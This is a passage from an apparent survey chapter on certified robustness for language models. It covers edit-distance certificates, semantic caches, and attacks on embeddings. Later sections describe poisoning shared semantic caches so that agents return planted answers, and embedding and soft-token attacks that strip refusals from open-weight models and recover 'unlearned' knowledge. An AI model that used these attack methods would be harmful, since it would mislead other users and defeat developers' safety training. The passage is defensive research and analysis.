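The rates for rephrasings come from only 50 sentences per dataset, and the raters often disagreed about which sentences had changed class. The second rater was also unsure about 26% of the medical rephrasings. Still, a small change in wording can change the class. One robot question was whether having emotions would "make you a computer or an actual human", which Vicuna rephrased as whether it would "make it a machine or a person". Both raters found the two sentences similar in meaning, but replacing "you" with "it" turns a question about the chatbot into one about computers in general.

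Even a modest error rate can put mislabelled sentences in many regions, because a region contains one if any of the rephrasings used to build it changes the class. If each rephrasing has a 20% chance of changing the class, and the errors are independent, a box built around five rephrasings has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of including at least one that does. Training on that box then teaches the classifier to give the wrong answer for that sentence, and verification certifies the wrong answer.

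The researchers tried to remove bad variants by discarding any whose cosine similarity to the original was 0.6 or less. This check relies on the same kind of encoder whose reliability is in doubt. The small encoder kept 67% of Vicuna's robot rephrasings and the largest kept 82%, so the choice of encoder affects which sentences count as paraphrases. More than 98% of the word edits, which include added negations, passed with every encoder. A negation does little harm in this dataset, because "are you not a chatbot?" is still a question about identity, but it could reverse an instruction.

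### Certifying texts instead of vectors

Another approach defines the neighbourhood by changes to the text, so everything in it is at least a string of words. The developer might list acceptable synonyms for each word and certify the model's answer for every combination. With four synonyms for each of 20 words, the text has 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, versions. Casadio and colleagues survey methods that avoid checking each one, either by calculating bounds that cover all the substitutions or by taking a vote over random ones, as in randomized smoothing.

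A synonym certificate depends on the quality of its synonym list. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, give the example of a sentence that calls an airline's response to delayed flights "thoughtful". Changing that word to "polite" can flip a language model's judgment of the sentiment. The model may be too sensitive to wording, but a polite response can also be useless to a stranded passenger, so it is not obvious that the judgment should stay the same.

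CluCERT is designed to keep random changes to a text close to its original meaning. A language model selects the most important words in the text. The method repeatedly masks some of them at random and fills the gaps with synonyms. It groups the resulting texts by the similarity of their vectors, keeps only the largest group, and takes a majority vote over the model's answers on those texts. With GPT-3.5, the average certificate covered 3.51 changed words for news topics, 1.58 for the sentiment of short film reviews and 1.16 for school mathematics problems.

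These guarantees depend on assumptions that may not hold. The calculation estimates one term by assuming that the model's answer is independent of whether the changed words were masked. The proof also treats masking as removing a changed word completely, but the method replaces the word with a synonym, which can keep some of its meaning. CluCERT counts changes among the selected words, so the certificate does not cover an edit that causes the language model to select different words.

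The mathematics result has a more basic problem. Wang and colleagues define the certificate to cover any replacement of the stated number of words, not just synonyms. An average above 1 means some problems have a certificate for at least one replaced word. But replacing "three" with "five" usually changes the correct answer. If the certificate is valid for that change, it guarantees an invariance failure, in which the model's answer stays the same when it should change.

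### How AdaptDel certifies a number of edits

Synonym certificates don't cover added or deleted words, but certificates based on edit distance do. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. LipsLev, a method by Rocamora and colleagues, provides such certificates by limiting the Lipschitz constant of a convolutional classifier, so it needs no random sampling. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) reports that LipsLev has much lower accuracy and much weaker guarantees than methods based on random deletion, including its own.

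Random deletion is randomized smoothing with missing words in place of noise. It deletes each word in each copy with probability q before the vote. Suppose someone replaces r words in the original. A random copy loses all r of them with probability qʳ, and what remains is then the same whether it came from the original text or the altered one. Only the other copies, a share of 1 − qʳ, can change the vote. In the worst case, all of them voted for the winning answer before the edit and none do afterwards. If the winning answer originally had probability p and there are only two possible answers, the decision is therefore safe when

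p − (1 − qʳ) > 1/2.

With p = 0.99, the number of replaced words that this formula certifies depends on the deletion rate:

| Words deleted | Replaced words certified |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 3 |
| 90% | 6 |
| 95% | 13 |

A high deletion rate gives a larger guarantee but leaves the classifier little text. Earlier methods used one rate for every text, while AdaptDel uses a higher rate for longer texts. In IMDB film reviews, one version deletes 90% of the words in reviews of up to 230 words and leaves about 23 words on average in longer ones. A 460-word review therefore gets a rate of 95%, which raises the guarantee in the example from 6 replaced words to 13.

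Adding or removing words changes a text's length and therefore its deletion rate, so the full proof is more complicated. AdaptDel works in three steps:

1. It classifies 1,000 random copies to choose the answer and another 4,000 to estimate the probabilities of the top two answers.
2. For each number of edits r, it goes through every mix of insertions, deletions and substitutions that adds up to r. It calculates the lowest probability the top answer could then have and the highest the runner-up could have.
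3. It increases r until the runner-up could catch up, and certifies the last value at which it could not.

Each certificate holds with 95% confidence. Huang and colleagues tested the method with RoBERTa, an older text encoder that they trained to classify texts with missing words.

| Task | Average length in words | Accuracy without deletion | Accuracy with AdaptDel | Average edits certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
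| Star ratings of Yelp reviews | 134 | 69.3% | 57.0% | 0.99 |
| Sentiment of IMDB film reviews | 231 | 93.5% | 88.0% | 2.86 |
| Spam emails | 228 | 98.0% | 97.7% | 6.25 |
| Unreliable news | 270 | 99.2% | 97.9% | 5.65 |

AdaptDel+, a variant that tunes the number of remaining words for each range of lengths, certified an average of 12.35 edits for spam and 10.69 for news, counting misclassified texts as zero. That is about twice as many as the earlier fixed-rate method certified. The method works best where a few surviving words can identify the class. Accuracy falls by 12 percentage points on star ratings, where choosing between four and five stars probably depends more on exact wording.

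The same dependence makes the method unsuitable for short instructions. At a deletion rate of 90%, about 73% of the copies of "delete the file" would contain no words.

### Which changes fall outside the guarantee?

An edit certificate gives no protection against an attacker who changes more words than it covers. Huang and colleagues ran TextFooler, an attack that replaces important words with similar ones, on 200 film reviews. AdaptDel's accuracy fell from 86.0% to 48.5%, which doesn't contradict its certificates because the attack was not limited to the certified number of edits. AdaptDel's random deletion still helped considerably, since a model with adversarial training but no deletion fell from 94% to 10%. On spam, AdaptDel lost only two percentage points.

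Edit distance has its own version of the embedding gap. "Remove the file" and "delete the folder" are each one edit away from "delete the file". "Do not delete the file" is two edits away, and "get rid of the document" is four. A certificate large enough to cover "get rid of the document" therefore also covers the negation and the command to delete the folder. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance is only a stand-in for similarity of meaning.

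The number of texts in a certified region can therefore be misleading. With AdaptDel+, the median region for a spam email contains more than 10⁷² texts, but nearly all of them are the original with a few arbitrary words inserted or substituted. An ordinary paraphrase can easily fall outside the region. Vicuna's rephrasings of the robot questions kept only about 64% of the original words, even after the small encoder's cosine filter had removed the most distant ones. Rewording a 228-word email to the same degree would remove about 80 words. Each missing word requires at least one edit, and AdaptDel+ certifies only 12 edits on average.

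## Can a system be too smooth?

A certified region wide enough to include an ordinary paraphrase may also include a negation, and the certificate then guarantees a wrong answer. Tramèr and colleagues argue that this problem isn't specific to any one method. Whenever the distance that defines a region fits the task badly, making a model more stable within that region removes sensitivity failures but creates invariance failures, because the model also responds less to real changes of meaning.

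### One sentence and two neighbours

Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the oracle if every input lies closer to all inputs with the same true label than to any input with a different label. If x and x₁ share a label and x₂ has another, alignment requires

dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂).

One exception is enough to make the distance misaligned.

In the invented plane, let x be "delete the file", x₁ "remove the file" and x₂ "do not delete the file". The assistant should treat x and x₁ alike and x₂ differently, but x₁ is at distance 1.41 from x and x₂ is at distance 1. Suppose a developer trains the assistant to give the same output throughout a ball around x. If the radius is below 1.41, the ball leaves out "remove the file", which the assistant may still ignore. If the radius is above 1, the ball includes "do not delete the file", so the assistant deletes the file when told not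 to. With a radius of 1.2, it can make both mistakes.

This limits what a ball can guarantee, but even with a radius of 0.9, the assistant may still handle both sentences correctly because it saw enough similar examples in training. The conflict affects developers who rely on the ball to cover paraphrases, or who choose a radius without knowing how close the nearest change of meaning is.

### Why an aligned distance is hard to build

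Tramèr and colleagues prove that building an aligned distance, the obvious remedy, is as hard as solving the task perfectly, because anyone who has either can easily construct the other.

Someone with an aligned distance needs only one labelled example of each class to build a classifier that never makes a mistake. To classify a new input, they measure its distance to each example and copy the label of the nearest. Alignment guarantees that the nearest example is the one from the correct class, because it has the same label as the input and the others don't. Conversely, someone with a perfect classifier can build an aligned distance by setting the distance between two inputs to 0 if they get the same label and 1 if they don't.

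A developer with an aligned distance for a safety filter could therefore sort every possible request into dangerous or harmless using one example of each, so building that distance is at least as hard as building a perfect filter.

Alignment is a very strong requirement. In the invented plane, "the weather is fine" and "do not delete the file" both call for no deletion, so alignment requires them to be closer together than "do not delete the file" and "delete the file" are. But the first pair is 8.06 apart and the second pair is 1 apart. Any encoder that groups sentences by topic will fail in this way. A useful certificate needs much less. It only requires rewordings of each input to lie closer to that input than changes of meaning do. The lemma rules out an easy way to get a perfect distance, but it does not show that this local ordering is as hard to achieve as the whole task.

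### A certified model that disagreed with people

Tramèr and colleagues tested their argument on MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They chose it because it was the only image task on which researchers had made models robust to large changes in the input. Pixel values range from 0 to 1, and they allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.4. One published model came with a proof that it gives the correct digit under any such change for 87% of the test images.

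Changes of that size can make a person read one digit as another. The researchers made 100 altered images automatically, by shifting each digit's pixels towards those of a similar image of a different digit. One researcher made 50 more by hand in an image editor. The team asked 40 people to read the altered digits, mixed with unaltered ones.

| | Automated images | Hand-made images |
|---|---|---|
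| People agreed on a new digit | 37% | 88% |
| The certified model agreed with people | 60% | 12% |

The 60% comes from the paper's introduction, and its detailed results give 63%. The model kept the original label on 96% of the automated images, as expected from its certificate. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed agreement with the original label, which was no longer right for many of these images.

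On images that people read differently after changes of up to 0.3, a network with no defence matched people's new labels 33% of the time, while two networks hardened against such changes never did. Training for smaller changes didn't fully solve the problem, since even models trained to withstand changes below 0.1 did worse than the undefended network. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data helped, but models trained to withstand large changes still did worse than the undefended network.

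### Why ordinary tests miss the problem

A model can ignore changes that matter and still score well on a test set. Tramèr and colleagues explain this with an artificial task. One entry in each input is +0.5 or −0.5 and fully determines the true label. Another is +1 or −1 and is almost unrelated to the label in the world at large, but collecting and cleaning a dataset can accidentally strengthen its link to the label.

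For example, their formulas allow the second entry to match the label 50.5% of the time in the world but 95% of the time in the dataset. A classifier that uses only this entry is 95% accurate on the dataset, and changing each entry by less than 1 cannot alter its answer. But changing the first entry by slightly more than 0.5 reverses the true label. The classifier has 95% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.99, yet someone can make it wrong on every input within that radius. More test data from the same source would not reveal the fault, because it has the same accidental link.

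The conflict mostly hasn't arisen yet for larger photographs. In one example from Tramèr and colleagues, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes the image by a Euclidean distance of 19, the same as barely visible random noise. Current certificates for photographs of this size cover radii of about 0.14 to 1, far too small to include the pineapple image. Such invariance failures would become a practical concern only if certified radii grew much larger or the object that mattered were very small.

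### Do learned embeddings escape the argument?

Distances between learned embeddings follow meaning much better than distances between pixels do, but in about 23% of the near-paraphrase pairs that Cao tested, the negation was closer than the paraphrase. For those pairs, any radius that includes the paraphrase also includes the negation. A learned distance therefore makes the conflict less common but doesn't remove it.

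A general-purpose encoder also has to serve many tasks, whose requirements can conflict. A file assistant needs "delete the file" to be closer to "remove the file" than to "do not delete the file". A program that sorts messages by verb needs the opposite, so no single distance can be aligned with both tasks.

Developers can retrain an encoder for one task. HedgeMPNet, for example, was retrained for negation but lost accuracy in retrieval and clustering. The better the distance between embeddings fits the task, the more of the task the encoder has already solved. A certificate for a classifier built on top of the encoder cannot detect the encoder's remaining mistakes.

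### When closeness is the decision

In some systems, no classifier stands between the distance and the decision. The clearest case is a semantic cache, which saves money and time by reusing a language model's earlier answers. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems*, describe how GPTCache, the largest open-source version, works:

1. It encodes the new query as a vector and finds the most similar stored queries.
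2. It scores these candidates with a second, more accurate model.
3. If the best score reaches a threshold, 0.8 by default, it returns the stored answer without running the language model. This is called a hit.
4. Otherwise, the language model answers the query, and the cache stores the new query and answer for later use.

The cloud platforms of Amazon, Microsoft and Alibaba offer a simpler version of semantic caching that uses the same model for both scores. An application's users can share its cache, so one person may receive an answer written for somebody else.

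For vectors of length one, a cosine of at least 0.8 means a distance of at most √(2 − 1.6), or about 0.63. The cache can return the same answer to every query that close to a stored one. Its output is perfectly stable within that region without any training or proof, but every query there that needs a different answer is an invariance failure.

In the invented plane, "remove the file" has a cosine of 0.96 with "delete the file", and "do not delete the file" has 0.99. A cache with a threshold of 0.95 would return its stored reply to "delete the file" for both. Raising the threshold to 0.97 would reject the paraphrase but still accept the negation. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) state the general rule in *Similarity Is Not Validity*: any threshold that accepts a query that can share the stored answer also accepts every query at least as similar to the stored one, including those that need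 a different answer. This is the misalignment that Tramèr and colleagues describe, with a threshold in place of a radius.

Such cases are common in real traffic. Zhang, Yao and colleagues replayed public collections of prompts through a cache that used the e5 encoder and a threshold of 0.90. They counted a hit as valid if the collection's labels put both prompts in the same group.

| Collection | Prompts | Hits that were invalid |
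|---|---|---|
| Conversations with chatbots | 63,796 | 84.2% |
| Search queries | 60,000 | 85.8% |
| Classification requests | 45,000 | 46.7% |

These figures show that a threshold that sounds cautious can let through mostly wrong answers. They don't show that semantic caches are usually wrong, because a cosine of 0.90 is a stricter standard in some encoders than in others, and a sensible operator would tune the threshold. The labels also contain mistakes. Singh, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures*, checked some by hand and found occasional inconsistencies between near-duplicate prompts.

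Thresholds also reject queries that could safely share an answer. Singh and colleagues give the example of "Can my dog have honey?" and "What's the word on my dog having honey?", whose similarity can fall below a cautious threshold.

### Locality and the avalanche effect

Semantic caches resemble hash tables, an older technique. A hash function turns data of any size into a short key of fixed length, which a computer uses to look up a stored result. Because there are more possible inputs than keys, some inputs must share a key, which is called a collision. Cryptographers make collisions hard to find by requiring the avalanche effect, in which a tiny change to the input changes the key unpredictably. Under one strict standard, flipping one bit of the input should flip each bit of the key with 50% probability, so about 128 bits of a 256-bit key would change.

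A semantic cache needs locality, meaning that similar inputs get similar keys. A cryptographic hash has the opposite property, because a small change to the input produces an unrelated key. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the two properties conflict. A cache that used a cryptographic hash would never confuse "delete the file" with "do not delete the file", but it would also treat "delete teh file" as completely new. A semantic cache can recognise the typo because its keys change gradually with the input. Gradual change also makes collisions easier to find, because someone searching for one can tell when they are getting closer.

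Zhang, Liu and colleagues consider this conflict inherent in semantic caching. Existing encoders do have it, but locality alone doesn't cause it. A perfect encoder could place all queries with the same answer close together and all others far away, so its keys would have locality of meaning and no harmful collisions. The alignment lemma explains why nobody can count on having such an encoder.

### How many hits have to be wrong?

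Zhang, Liu and colleagues also derive a lower limit on the share of hits that are wrong. Let s be the share of queries for which the stored answer would be right, and h the share for which the cache returns it, known as the hit rate. Then

share of hits that are wrong ≥ 1 − s/h.

Suppose the stored answer would be right for 30 out of 100 queries, and the cache returns it for 40. At least 10 of those 40 hits, or 25%, are wrong. If the operator lowers the threshold until the cache returns it for 60, at least half the hits are wrong.

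The limit follows from counting alone, so it applies however good the encoder is. When the hit rate is below 30%, the limit doesn't indicate whether the cache's answers are right. A cache that answers 20 queries could be right every time or wrong every time, depending on which queries it answers. Operators rarely know s, so they can't tell from the hit rate alone when it has exceeded s.

### Collisions between unrelated texts

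Sentences that differ by a negation or a swapped detail collide because they are similar. *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, presented at the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, shows that people can also make unrelated texts collide. They can engineer a text whose vector lies close to that of an unrelated query, store an answer under it, and have the cache return that answer to someone else. In the main tests on an open-source cache, more than 80% of ordinary queries received a planted entry, compared with none in normal operation. The rates were similar on Amazon's and Microsoft's services.

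An encoder has to represent an unlimited number of texts in a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, and it is trained mostly on sentences that people would write. Its distances between ordinary sentences can be good while unusual strings end up almost anywhere. Collisions (unrelated texts with similar embeddings) constructed with one encoder also worked on others in about 50% to 87% of cases, so using a different or secret encoder is not a dependable defence.

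The consequences are worse when the cache stores an AI agent's actions. In a test of tool-using agents, the share of tasks with the correct result fell from 87.0% to 3.2%. A cache hit skips the language model, so the model could not detect the error.

Wu and colleagues reached similar conclusions independently, and their planted entries used mostly natural language. They reported the problem to the three cloud providers. Alibaba confirmed the risk and said it would add a warning to its documentation. Amazon and Microsoft were still investigating when the study appeared.

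Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested three mitigations. Mixing a secret string into every query before encoding it lowered the rate of planted hits by at most 21 percentage points. Refusing to store unnatural-looking text can catch crude collisions, but fluent ones look normal. Giving each user a separate cache stops planted answers from reaching other people but has a drawback discussed below.

### What better thresholds can do

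Semantic caches don't have to rely on one fixed threshold. *vCache* (Schroeder, Desai and colleagues, 2025) gives each stored query its own threshold and adjusts it as the system runs. The cache sometimes sends a query to the language model even though it has a similar one stored, then compares the new answer with the stored answer. It uses these comparisons to estimate how likely reuse is to be correct at each level of similarity. The operator sets the highest acceptable error rate, and the cache reuses an answer only when its estimate is safely within that limit. Schroeder and colleagues report that their method stayed within the limit in every experiment, with up to 12.5 times as many cache hits as earlier methods and error rates up to 26 times lower.

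A newer method, presented in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (2026), stayed within error limits of 3% and 5% in all 12 main comparisons across different encoders and query collections. Its hit rate was about 10 percentage points higher than vCache's.

However, an individual threshold can't accept a paraphrase and reject a query with a different meaning that lies closer to the entry. In the invented plane, the threshold for "delete the file" would have to be above 0.99 to exclude the negation, and the paraphrase would then never produce a hit. The method limits errors on entries like this one by giving up reuse. An error rate measured on ordinary traffic is also weak evidence of how the method handles queries designed to collide with a particular entry.

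An answer that agrees with the language model can still be false. *Many Steps into One* (2026) tested a simplified version of vCache on hard questions, which the language model answered correctly only 8% to 38% of the time. Between 62% and 92% of the cache's hits were wrong because the cache was repeating the model's errors, which vCache's limit doesn't count.

### What second checks can do

A cache can also check a possible hit by some means other than the distance between two query vectors. Zhang, Yao and colleagues explain that this should help because an encoder discards some of the text's information, so two queries may differ in an important way that no comparison of their vectors can detect. They trained a classifier to detect planted entries using only the two query vectors, and it caught 61.5% of them while rejecting about 5% of valid hits. A classifier that used three measurements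 derived from the text and the stored answer caught 96.7%.

In *LaCache*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) have a small language model write the first 20 or so tokens of a fresh answer when a query matches a stored one. The cache then compares these tokens with the beginning of the stored answer. They prove that this catches a planted answer with high probability if the planted answer differs enough in meaning from the true one and its opening reflects the difference. In their tests, the check reduced hits on planted answers to almost zero and preserved over 90% of useful hits.

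Those assumptions can fail for short factual answers. The false answer "The highest mountain in the Alps is the Matterhorn" shares its first seven words with the correct answer, which names Mont Blanc. Zhang, Yao and colleagues compared several checks on three types of planted entry, including fluent questions that lead to an incorrect fact. They set each check to reject about 5% of valid hits.

| Check | Planted entries blocked, by type | Added time per hit |
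|---|---|---|
| Raise the cosine threshold | 24%–96% | none |
| Compare the beginnings of the answers (LaCache) | 37%–100% | 109 milliseconds |
| Ask a language model to compare the queries | 70%–100% | 4.4 seconds |
| Compare shortened versions of the stored query | 82%–98% | 0.02 milliseconds |

The last check, their own, deletes parts of the stored query and measures whether the rest moves closer to the new query. Deleting part of a genuine paraphrase usually moves it farther away, while deleting unrelated text moves it closer. Because deleting some harmless phrases, such as "please answer briefly", has the same effect, the method also checks whether the deleted text influenced the stored answer.

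This check is fast and effective against planted entries, but it doesn't solve the ordinary problem of wrong hits, because an innocent question about a different year or city contains no foreign material to delete. On the chatbot conversations, where 84.2% of hits were invalid, the check rejected 30.6% of all hits and 5.3% of valid ones. About 78% of the remaining hits would still be invalid.

Checks designed for a specific field can catch such differences. *Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources* (2026) describes a system for business data in which questions about different regions, periods or measures often had cosine similarities above 0.95. Its cache compares these details separately. In a test with 200 queries, it reused an answer for 47 of the 54 queries that allowed it and for none of the other 146. A cache based on embeddings alone would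 have reused answers for all 146. The checks added about 20 milliseconds per query. Because the test included only 146 queries that needed a new answer, the true error rate on such queries could still be as high as about 2%. The approach also depends on knowing in advance which details matter, which is feasible for sales figures but much harder for open conversation.

A language model can make more general comparisons. Singh and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 judge 100 borderline pairs of queries, and it agreed with people on 99. Waiting for each judgment would cancel much of the time that caching saves, so their system answers the user first and runs the judge afterwards. If the judge approves the match, later users with similar queries get the stored answer. In simulations, this let the system serve up to 3.9 times as many queries from a set of answers that its operators had checked in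 advance. The simulations used the collections' labels in place of a real judge, so this result assumes a judge that always matches those labels. The system also never reviews hits above the original threshold, where a negated query is likely to score.

### What separate caches cost

If each user has a separate cache, nobody can plant an answer for anyone else. But Wu and colleagues point out that a single user rarely asks the same thing twice, so most of the benefit of semantic caching comes from sharing answers between users. With separate caches, there are fewer hits, the language model runs more often, and different users' caches store many near-identical entries. Separate caches also don't prevent ordinary invariance failures. A user who types "delete the file" and later "do not delete the file" can still get the first answer both times.

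A cache that accepts only exact matches avoids both problems, but it misses every paraphrase. The choice between these designs depends mainly on how much harm a wrong answer could do. Reusing a slightly unsuitable film recommendation does little harm, but an agent that can delete files or trade shares should probably not reuse an action just because two requests have similar vectors.

### Document retrieval and similarity filters

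Search systems that find documents for a language model also rely on nearness, but a wrong match does less direct damage. Zhang, Yao and colleagues note that the language model still reads the retrieved text before it answers, while a cache sends its stored answer straight to the user. The model may detect that a document about last year's prices doesn't answer a question about this year's. But it can't use a document the search missed, and it may base its answer on a false one. A search that always returns the ten nearest documents also returns ten when none is relevant.

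Some safety filters block any request whose vector is close enough to that of a known dangerous one. Smoothness helps such a filter recognise rewordings that its developers never listed. It can also make the filter block "How do I avoid mixing bleach and ammonia?" because the question resembles a request to mix them. Treating the two requests as alike is an invariance failure, and here it causes a false alarm, which is annoying and occasionally harmful. In a filter that allows any request close to a known safe one, the same failure lets a dangerous request through.

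Unrelated texts can also look more similar than they are, because many encoders add nearly the same vector to every text's embedding. *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (Ren, Sun and Liang, 2025) proposes correcting this bias by removing the shared direction. Doing so slightly improved classification in most of the 38 models tested.

A filter's threshold has to suit both the encoder and how harmful each kind of mistake would be. A developer who copies a threshold of 0.8 from one encoder to another may block almost everything or almost nothing. Even a well-chosen threshold can't block a dangerous question and allow a harmless one if the encoder places the harmless one closer to the known dangerous example.

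## What do attacks on embeddings show about safety training?

Jailbreaks and planted cache entries start as text. In an embedding-space attack, someone who runs a language model on their own computer skips the text and changes the model's input vectors directly. They search for vectors that produce a behaviour the developers tried to prevent, without changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

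Let e be the vectors of a prompt, δ a change to them, and S(e + δ) a score for how closely the model's output matches the behaviour the attacker wants. The attack looks for

the δ with the highest S(e + δ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ r.

With a small limit r, the search stays near a real prompt. Many studies set no limit, which changes what a successful attack means. Some leave the prompt unchanged and add extra vectors, called soft tokens, which don't have to match any word.

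### Who can change the vectors?

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2023) points out that closed models usually accept only text. Vectors found on one model also can't be reused directly on another, because each model has its own embedding space. The attack is therefore mainly available to people who run open-weight models, which anyone can download. According to *TamperBench* (2026), the best of these now trail the best closed models by only several months.

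Attackers can also use images or audio on models that accept them, because pixel values can change in much finer steps than words. A user can send an altered image to a closed model, though finding one that works is harder without the weights.

### What is lost when a vector becomes a word

A user who can only type has far fewer points to choose from, because each position in the prompt has to hold one of the model's token embeddings. OpenAI's open-weight models have 201,088 tokens, which makes about 10¹⁰⁶ possible prompts of 20 tokens. That is too many to search exhaustively, but they are still isolated points with no text between them.

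Researchers usually turn an arbitrary vector back into text by rounding it to the nearest token embedding. Suppose the closest neighbour of the token "delete" is at distance 1. Rounding then erases any change to "delete" smaller than 0.5, because the changed vector is still closest to "delete". *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) reports perturbations that changed the embeddings substantially but left the nearest tokens the same.

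Replacing "delete" with any other token moves the embedding vector by at least 1, so a norm ball of radius 0.5 around "delete" contains no other text. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that a change of tokens can exceed the certified radius in its own robustness analysis. Small moves in embedding space may therefore not include any small edits to the text.

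Larger changes also lose much of their effect when rounded. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) studied soft prompts, which are sequences of vectors that developers train to make a model perform a task. Citing that work, *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (2023) reports that rounding a well-trained soft prompt to its nearest tokens makes it perform much worse.

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) tested the same gap with a harmless goal, making a model answer in German. Twenty soft tokens succeeded on 96.7% of 30 prompts with Gemma-2-2B and on 93.3% with Qwen3-1.7B, far better than twenty ordinary tokens optimised for the same goal. Some of the difference may come from the search, which could have missed good combinations of ordinary tokens. Soft tokens can also push a model too far. When the researchers doubled the target strength of the effect, Qwen's success rate fell to 70% because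 it often returned nothing.

### What the 2024 attacks revealed

In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) attacked four open models, including Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, with no limit on the size of the attack. When they ran a separate search for each harmful request, they got at least one response without a refusal for 99.4% to 100% of the requests. They also optimised a single set of vectors on half of the requests, and it succeeded at least once on close to 100% of the other half.

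The result with shared vectors is more informative because those vectors couldn't have contained answers to requests that weren't used to find them, so the content had to come from the models. Safety training had suppressed a behaviour the models could still produce. It is less clear how much dangerous knowledge they had, because Schwinn and colleagues mainly looked for the absence of typical refusal phrases and didn't check whether the answers were correct.

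They then tested unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. They mainly used a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. On 55 questions about the books, the original model answered 34.5% correctly and the unlearned one 3.6%. The attack raised the unlearned model's score to 30.9%.

The comparison behind this apparently near-complete recovery is uneven. The attack counted as successful if any of its many responses contained the right answer, while the original model had one attempt per question. Repeatedly sampling random responses from the unlearned model, without any attack, reached 27.8%, so most of the "forgotten" knowledge could be recovered by sampling alone.

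### When the vector supplies the answer

An attack with no size limit can also make a model produce facts it never learned. In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) used TOFU, a set of facts about invented authors. They counted how many soft tokens it took to make a model give a particular answer.

| Model | Soft tokens needed, Llama 2 | Soft tokens needed, Llama 3 |
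|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the facts | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| Trained on the facts | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| Trained on them, then unlearned (seven methods) | 3.06–3.40 | 3.11–3.33 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The test also "recovers" the facts from models that never learned them. An auditor who tested only the unlearned models would miss this and conclude that unlearning had failed.

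In the most extreme case, one soft token was enough to make a model output 150 random characters, and ten were enough for more than 400. A single vector has ample room for 150 characters. If it consists of 4,096 numbers stored at 16 bits each, it holds 65,536 bits, while 150 characters drawn at random from 94 symbols take about 980. The search can in effect store the text in the vector, and the model then outputs it.

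This doesn't fully explain the 2024 results. Chen, Xu and colleagues searched for vectors that produced the exact text of an answer. Schwinn and colleagues targeted a response that didn't contain the answer, and their shared vectors still recovered 28.6% of the answers to Harry Potter questions they had left out of the search. However, they didn't run the same attack on a control model that had never been trained on the books.

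*Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) proposes measuring how far a model is from showing a behaviour by the number of soft tokens needed to produce it. The table suggests that this is a poor measure for single facts. It is more plausible for general skills, because the method optimises the soft tokens over many examples at once, which leaves less room to store each answer.

Other audits check for the knowledge inside the model instead of forcing the model to reveal it. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) measured how much of the knowledge remained in models' internal representations and found that models that retained more were more vulnerable to attacks. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) applied an internal measure to 398 public unlearned models and found that most kept more access to the knowledge than a model trained without it. The measure predicted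 how quickly and how fully further training would restore the knowledge, but not which facts would return. Better evidence therefore still supports the broad conclusion of 2024 that unlearning often hides knowledge without deleting it.

### Was the unsafe vector anywhere near a real prompt?

Output stability only concerns vectors within a limited radius of a real prompt, so an unsafe vector far outside that radius doesn't contradict it. The attacks by Schwinn and colleagues, the attacks by Chen, Xu and colleagues, and the German experiment had no size limit. They show that certain outputs are reachable somewhere in the space, which is unsurprising given how easily soft tokens can produce random characters. A model could pass every test within a sensible radius of every real prompt and still be vulnerable to all of these attacks.

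An attack on embeddings tests the neighbourhood of a prompt only if its size is limited, and that limit has to be set relative to the distances between token embeddings. In the example with "delete", a radius of 0.3 covers vectors that all round to the same token, while a radius of 3 could include many other words, some of which should change the answer.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, limited the size of the changes their attack could make to embeddings. They tested 65 versions of Llama 3 8B made with eight methods intended to remove hazardous knowledge of biology. Their embedding attack changed the vectors of an introductory sentence that was the same for every question. Because a single change had to work for all the questions, it couldn't simply supply each answer.

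Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Embedding Poisoning* that there is a range of small perturbations within which a model stops refusing but still responds to the original topic. Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026) showed in *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations* that even small random changes can break refusal in six small open-weight models, though two of these seldom refused consistently even without the changes. So the stability against random noise that other researchers measured on ordinary text doesn't always extend to refusals.

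These size-limited results are the evidence against the claim that safety training holds throughout a neighbourhood of embeddings. They suggest that a model can represent a request well enough to answer it at points where it no longer refuses. In terms of the three claims, meaning is roughly preserved over a larger radius than refusal, which is a sensitivity failure.

### Why are some directions so sensitive?

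One explanation builds on the idea that models represent more concepts than they have dimensions, which was mentioned earlier as a possible cause of plateaus. Researchers call this superposition, and they call a concept with its own direction, such as "is in French", a feature.

Suppose a model reads the strength of feature j by measuring how far its hidden state extends in that feature's direction. The result is

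aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ · vᵢ),

where aᵢ is the strength of feature i, vᵢ is its direction (with length 1), and the sum runs over all the other features. The first term is the true value and the sum is interference. Ordinary inputs activate few features at a time, which keeps the interference small.

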